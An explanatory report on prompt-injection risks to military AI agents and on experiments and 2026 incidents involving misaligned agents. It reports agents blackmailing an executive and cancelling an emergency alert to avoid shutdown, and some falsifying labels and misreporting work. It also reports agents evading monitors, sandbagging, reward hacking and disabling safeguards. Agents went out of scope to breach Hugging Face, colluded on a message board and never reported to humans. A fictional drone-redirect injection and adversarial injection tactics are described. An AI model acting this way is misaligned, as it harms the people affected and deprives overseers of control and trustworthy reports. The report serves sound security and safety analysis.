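### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

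The user's request, the standing instructions and the documents an agent fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Software can put markers around a captured document to show that it is data, and developers train models to ignore instructions inside them. But the model computes each new token from the whole sequence, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore those instructions.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which a stranger types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the stranger's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix is impossible for language models because they don't separate instructions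 from other text: "there is only ever 'next token'". He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", because someone without its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after every precaution. OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

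### Direct and indirect injection, poisoned training data and poisoned memory

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a user who got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants text in something it will read later. Indirect injection matters more in war, since an enemy rarely has an account on the other side's network.

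Poisoned training data affects an agent before anyone installs it. The attacker publishes documents that a developer later collects and uses to train the model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as misreporting one country's ships.

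An attacker can also poison an agent's memory, the notes it saves in a file or database for later jobs. If planted text gets into those notes, it enters the prompt of every job that loads them, even after someone has deleted the original document. Staff who notice the text can delete it from the notes, but they would have to retrain or replace a model that had been trained on poisoned data.

### Military inputs that an adversary can write to

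- **Open sources.** Anyone can publish on news sites and social media. ExecutiveGov describes a pro-Russian network of websites, called Pravda, that tries to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited sites associated with it.
- **Intercepted messages.** An enemy who suspects that someone is monitoring a radio channel can send messages meant for the eavesdropper.
- **Captured files.** Retreating troops can leave behind a phone or laptop that they want the other side to find.
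- **Partner reports.** An ally may have copied text from a poisoned source, and the report then arrives with the ally's credibility.
- **Text in images.** A model that interprets drone video can also read words painted on a roof.
- **Enemy computers.** An agent that breaks into a computer reads file names, logs and documents that its opponent controls. The US Army is seeking agents for such missions, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

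An adversary can also plant false information that contains no instructions, such as a fake cargo list. Military systems are vulnerable to this partly because they combine secret intelligence with public data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system that used both kinds of data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such an error can happen without deception, but an adversary who knew which public records the system used could try to cause another.

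### From planted text to wrong action: a fictional example

Suppose a brigade has an agent that summarises captured documents and can request drone flights. Soldiers find a phone in an abandoned house. Enemy intelligence officers have added a paragraph meant for an AI agent to one of the phone's 400 messages.

1. An officer uploads the messages and asks the agent for a summary of enemy supply routes.
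2. A tool fetches the messages, and the software adds them to the prompt that holds the officer's request.
3. The model treats the planted paragraph as part of its job. It requests a flight that moves a drone from a river crossing to a road 20 kilometres south.
4. The drone software checks the agent's account, finds that it may request flights, and accepts.
5. The model writes an accurate summary of the supply routes and leaves out the drone.

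Enemy vehicles cross the river that night. The officer had no reason to suspect anything, because the summary was good. The software logged the flight request, but the entry was one among dozens of legitimate tool calls. An approval step might not have helped either, since watching a road is a reasonable part of studying supply routes.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested agents against attacks of this kind in a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results. Participants tried to plant text that would make an agent take a harmful action related to its task. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide what had happened in its final message.

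The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5 percent of about 19,600. These rates count every attempt, including trial runs. Participants submitted only 67,634 attacks for judging, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded.

At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so sustained attacks kept succeeding even against the more robust models.

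Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. An enemy would have to find these things out. But a state could employ better attackers for much longer than three weeks. Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

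### What repeated attempts do to the rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are not fully independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of particularly strong attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but they keep failing on some tasks.

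Newer models do much better on fixed sets of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.1 percent with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with 15. The first figure is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23 percent of the runs, Anthropic's safety filters diverted the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

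Even a very low success rate can matter if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If an enemy published 1,000 documents with different attacks, and each had a 0.07 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 50 percent.

An attack success rate also depends on the attacks in the test. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figure of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Opus 5, compared with 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8 percent.

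Fixed attacks may also miss weaknesses that a persistent opponent would find. Anthropic's September card therefore includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives results with and without detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken |
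|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks but worse against Shade, so choosing a model requires more than one of these tests. The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds is also more informative than the share of attempts that succeed. With detectors, Opus 5 resisted more than 99 percent of attempts, yet Shade still succeeded in over a quarter of the scenarios. The test conditions favour the attacker, because a real enemy could seldom practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed.

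Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

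Other developers publish fewer injection results. VentureBeat found in a spring 2026 comparison that OpenAI had given a single score for known attacks and Google had given no injection results. The best-documented models therefore come from a company that the Pentagon has barred from its contracts, while GenAI.mil runs on ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, add warnings to its prompt, or filter out suspicious text. These methods lower the success rate of attacks people have already tried, but don't guarantee protection against new ones.

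In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting round a model's own rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Against two defences that emphasise the trusted part of the prompt, as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, but more than 95 percent of adapted ones did. The results for adapted attacks are the better guide to the threat from an intelligence service, which could also tailor its attacks and use plenty of computing power.

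Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers trained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. After training on 7,132 attacks from one tool, new attacks still succeeded against the model in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks. After training on 4,282 from the other, they succeeded in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection contained mostly rewordings of a few attacks. The exact figures are uncertain with only 40 tasks, but training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four comparisons.

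Both methods can make an agent less useful. Training can teach it to abandon a task whenever the data looks suspicious, and a filter that discards a document also discards any information the agent needed from it. With a filter called PromptGuard, an agent under attack finished only 16 percent of its tasks. An intelligence unit can hardly discard suspicious documents, because an enemy's attempt at deception is worth knowing about. An enemy could also make a genuine document look suspicious so that the filter discards it.

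The same researchers trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. One model avoided the loss, completing 65 percent of ordinary tasks compared with 62 percent before the training. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

### CaMeL and similar designs

Engineers can also assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage they can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design that uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but can't call any tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

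With CaMeL, the officer's request for a summary of supply routes would produce a plan to fetch the messages, extract the routes and write them up. The planted paragraph would reach only the quarantined model, whose output can't add a drone flight to the plan. This protection doesn't depend on how the enemy words the paragraph, as long as the software and its rules are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that checking this is difficult, partly because CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a programming language whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

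CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and agents using it performed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Intelligence work would probably suffer more, because the next step often depends on what a document contains. If a message mentions an ammunition depot, an analyst would want the agent to look for it in recent imagery. A CaMeL agent could do this only if the plan had allowed for it; otherwise it would have to ask the officer. Somebody also has to write the rules about which data may go where and update them as missions change.

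Even with CaMeL, the planted paragraph could cause the quarantined model to report false routes. If the officer had asked the agent to send a drone to whatever location the messages mentioned, the enemy could choose the location. A rule could hold any flight request based on captured material until a person approves it, but that person would have the usual difficulty spotting a plausible error. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, but tracking where information came from doesn't show whether it is true.

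David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an enemy's phone would then have no write access. It could still mislead the officer with a false summary, but a person would have to act on it. Tight limits on the agent's account also cap the damage, whichever defence fails.

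### Whether closed networks remove the problem

Attacks are harder on a network with no internet connection. An outside attacker can't send text directly to the agent or easily get stolen data out. The attacker also can't see whether an attempt worked, and that feedback is what made the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues so effective.

Planted instructions can reach an agent even on an isolated military network, because the agent is there to analyse material from outside. Staff bring in intercepted messages, captured files and public data, and any planted text comes with them. If the agent follows that text, it could move a drone or delete a target record without any connection to the enemy.

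The enemy can also practise on commercial models, because the Pentagon is putting them on its classified networks. Even if the exact version is secret, a similar public model may be good enough. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model in the competition and tried them on the others. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. That is a small number of attacks. The agents' tasks also stayed the same, so an enemy who had to guess at a military agent's tools and instructions would do worse. Keeping those details secret therefore helps, but it can't be the main defence.

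### Deceiving an enemy's agents

Armed forces can use the same weakness against an intruder's AI agents. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that participants in a US Army exercise discussed how to lure and manipulate an adversary's agents. An agent that breaks into a network has to read files the defender controls in order to navigate it. Text planted in those files could make the agent waste time, report false information or stop. Axios gives no results from the exercise. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command said the service was only beginning to work out how to defend its own AI.

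A defender usually can't test planted text on the enemy's model. The Gray Swan results suggest practising on the most robust model available, since attacks that beat strong models often work on weaker ones. Attacks that beat weaker models rarely work on stronger ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The defender's own maintenance agents may also read the planted files, so they would need to avoid the folders that hold them or have no power to act on what they find there.

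An attacking force would find it hard to protect its agents with a design like CaMeL. Such designs work best when the privileged model can write the plan before any model reads untrusted data, but an agent inside an unfamiliar network has to choose most of its next steps based on what it finds there.

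## What experiments on misaligned agents imply for weapons access

Keeping an enemy's text away from an agent doesn't prevent harmful actions that the agent takes with no enemy involved. Researchers have tested for this kind of misalignment in simulated offices and computer networks. The main experiments did not give an agent a weapon, so applying their results to armed agents requires several further inferences, some much better supported than others.

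### Blackmail and a cancelled emergency alert

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The scenario left the model few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail.

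Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. Telling them not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it. Rules of engagement that exist only in an agent's prompt could have the same weakness.

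In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert had gone to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it with a tool meant for false alarms. The executive would die only if the model made that tool call. Most of the models were willing to do so at least some of the time. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was extremely contrived.

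Later Claude models did much better. In September 2025 Anthropic reported almost no such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in similar scenarios. But the model misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models not to deceive. They taught the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting, then gave them 26 tests unlike those used in training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent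 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

This is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but the training may not account for all of it. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common.

Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. When a human asked about labels it had falsified, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims. An intelligence officer who questioned an agent about a suspicious label on an image might therefore get a second false answer.

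### Simulated attacks outside the assigned scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would attack systems outside their assigned scope. It gave them a very difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left an internet connection on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every tool call, so the tested models couldn't reach any real system.

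Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises a target through software it relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the tests left out an important part of the product's protection.

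The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI reports an earlier result from AISI's tests, in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It isn't clear why the 12 percent rate is so much lower than 29.2 percent. Precise instructions clearly help, but at a rate of 2 in 500, an agent that met the same situation 5,000 times a day would still go out of scope about 20 times a day.

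Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better behaviour, but it does not replace an enforced approval step.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In one, the company added an easier target, outside the assigned task, to some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests concern cyber agents that go out of scope when a task is too hard, but their results differ so much that a military buyer who saw only one could easily choose the wrong model.

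### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, weakens reassuring results because the model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

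Newer models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo found this in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. These rates count only suspicions written in the model's reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing so. Because Astra voiced this suspicion so often, and because Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't regard the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it is aligned or misaligned. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

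A model can also look worse than it is because it recognises a test. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was a simulation, and sometimes spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the 29.2 percent figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

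In earlier security incidents, however, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside the scope of their task. This mistake would be particularly dangerous in armed forces, which often train on the same software they use in operations. An agent that mistook a live target list for part of an exercise could reasonably conclude that no one would get hurt and transmit a real order.

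OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. A new model produces the last turn of each task, and software simulates the results of its tool calls. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these replays, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the replays are fairly realistic. An armed force could build a similar test from the logs of its own exercises and operations.

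*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", an agent that behaves well in every test and misbehaves only in use. The claim is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that such agents exist, but it explains why a military force would need to keep monitoring an agent that had passed all its tests.

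### From the laboratory to a weapon

Anyone who concludes from these experiments that an armed agent would be dangerous has to accept that the behaviour is real, the test resembles deployment, the agent would have the means to do harm, and safeguards would miss it.

The behaviour is the best-supported of these premises, because several organisations have recorded it with different models and tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Critics object mainly to how researchers interpret such behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with the work of researchers in the 1970s who claimed to have taught apes language, but relied on anecdotes and read human intentions into what the animals did. Large numbers of runs and comparisons between conditions address the complaint about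 anecdotes, but not the one about intentions. A model that blackmails an executive may be continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. The motive wouldn't change the harm done by a strike, but it matters for predicting behaviour, because a model that is completing a story might act quite differently when given a plain list of radar tracks.

It is more doubtful that the tests resemble deployment. Lynch and colleagues concede that they forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that presenting evidence of an affair alongside news of the shutdown may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option. Few headquarters will give an agent both a reason to expect replacement and a way to prevent it. Defenders of contrived tests compare them to crash tests, which engineers make severe on purpose. Even a one-in-a-million coincidence would come up about every 200 days for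 an agent that runs 5,000 times a day. Agents have also acted out of scope on real systems. In one evaluation, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

OpenAI's replays are more relevant to armed forces than the blackmail experiment because the tasks were ordinary. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 responses, or 0.063 percent, for serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged response, an employee asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. In another, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code. Astra seems to have been trying too hard to finish the job, and an agent with a target to process before a deadline could do the same.

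An agent's means consist of ability and access. Ability is growing quickly in cyber operations. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 23 runs that reached the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. However, a set-up error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and a real attacker would also have to avoid or outpace any defenders watching. An agent with write access to a missile battery's firing command needs little ability to fire it. A commander can withhold that access, but the agent might find a way around the limits on its account.

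The evidence on safeguards is mixed. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces designed to tempt them into mistakes. Instructions on when to stop and ask the user cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant tests.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are another safeguard, but a weakening one. When OpenAI told Astra to evade such monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI hasn't seen it pursue a broader misaligned plan unprompted. The company also expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions from the tool calls alone. This is some reassurance that they would catch a command to fire, but less that they would notice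 a slightly altered target record.

### What a clean test record can prove

Even a test with no failures leaves room for some in use. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

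n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an agent that runs 5,000 times a day, the rule gives the following limits.

| Test runs without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in use at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 a day |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | about 5 a week |
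| 54,218 | 0.0055% | about 2 a week |
| 5.5 million | 0.000055% | 1 a year |

The 20,000 runs match Apollo's test, in which Astra produced no false labels. The 54,218 runs match OpenAI's replays, in which the monitor found no action that was part of a broader misaligned plan. The true rates could be zero, but these tests can't show that they are. Testers would need about 5.5 million runs without a failure, three times as many as the agent performs in a year, to establish with 95 percent confidence that it would fail no more than once a year.

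The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Apollo's 20,000 runs all used one scenario, so they are weak evidence of how Astra would handle a different task. Evaluation awareness weakens the limit further. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises half the tests, only half the runs count and the upper limit doubles. If it recognises all of them, finding no failures sets no limit. A monitor that misses half of all failures would also double the limit.

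In the replays, the rate of serious overreach was 0.063 percent. At that rate, an agent that handled 5,000 similar tasks a day would take about three such actions daily. If an approval step caught 90 percent of them, one would still get through about every three days. The rate might be much higher or lower for military tasks than for coding, and only tests on military tasks can show which.

### Risk ratings and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

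Developers' risk ratings mostly describe what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same cybersecurity rating and rated it High for biological and chemical capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

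A high capability rating doesn't mean that a model is likely to misbehave. OpenAI considers Astra more dangerous than Sol in cyber operations but also better aligned. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not entirely negligible. That judgement concerned the model's uses at the time and would not apply to a targeting cell that gave a model write access to weapons.

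In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how it behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users.

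OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Jain said the company would investigate the cause and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault is similar to one of those that stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

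The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 shows that a developer can detect these faults and will sometimes give up a release because of them. But OpenAI set its release standard for office work and programming, where a misleading progress report usually does less harm than in a targeting cell.

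## AI agents that left their assigned scope in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and AISI soon found that agents in their own tests had also targeted real organisations. Nobody had ordered any of these attacks, which all started in tests of hacking ability rather than on military networks. In September, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for exceeding its authorised scope in tests.

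In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. The same day, staff at METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI risks, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The other main first-hand accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

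| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Attack a test program through one specified flaw | Find hidden data on a fictional network | Solve cybersecurity challenges |
| Intended boundary | No internet access and no contact between agents | No internet access | Open internet access, with no explicit list of prohibited actions |
| What the agents did | Took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Entered real systems in four separate incidents | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations |
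| Time to discovery | Nine days after the break-in | About three months for the earliest of three cases, about seven for the fourth | Three days at most |
| Harm | Loss of private code, data and credentials | Loss of credentials, access to live data, malicious software on 15 systems | None known |
| First response | Stopped the test, then shut down the main model | Stopped all cyber tests | Stopped the test |

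### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but all could fetch software from the same internal store.

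The agents used that store to leave one another messages, and from 8 July they also used it to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

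Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

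### Chasing a passing score

OpenAI classes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way a task's designers did not intend. Much of it began with tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

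Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the secret strings without attacking anything. They could have submitted the strings and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent check.

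Both reports indicate that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on a test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for there. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

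OpenAI's training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with an exact time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have considered their search cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read later are consistent with the employee's view, since one agent, for example, held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But the transcripts contradict Fortune's suggestion about cheating, because agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope.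 One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

### Agents that took direction from other agents

The main message board started with one agent's request for help on an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An agent with a large remaining budget began assigning work to others. Because the results might help the group, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

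Agents also began to treat the board as an authority. One asked it for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent refused, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. Yet agents on the board kept hacking the company. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

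Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had no way to report. OpenAI could fairly easily give agents a reporting channel, though nobody knows whether these agents would have used it.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. The problem may not be limited to OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

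The investigation has several weaknesses, most of which the three investigators point out themselves. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators spent six days at the company and had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not notice the model lying about what it read, but aren't confident they would have.

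### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had run these tests with Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The prompt told each agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through a barrier to reach the internet.

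In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

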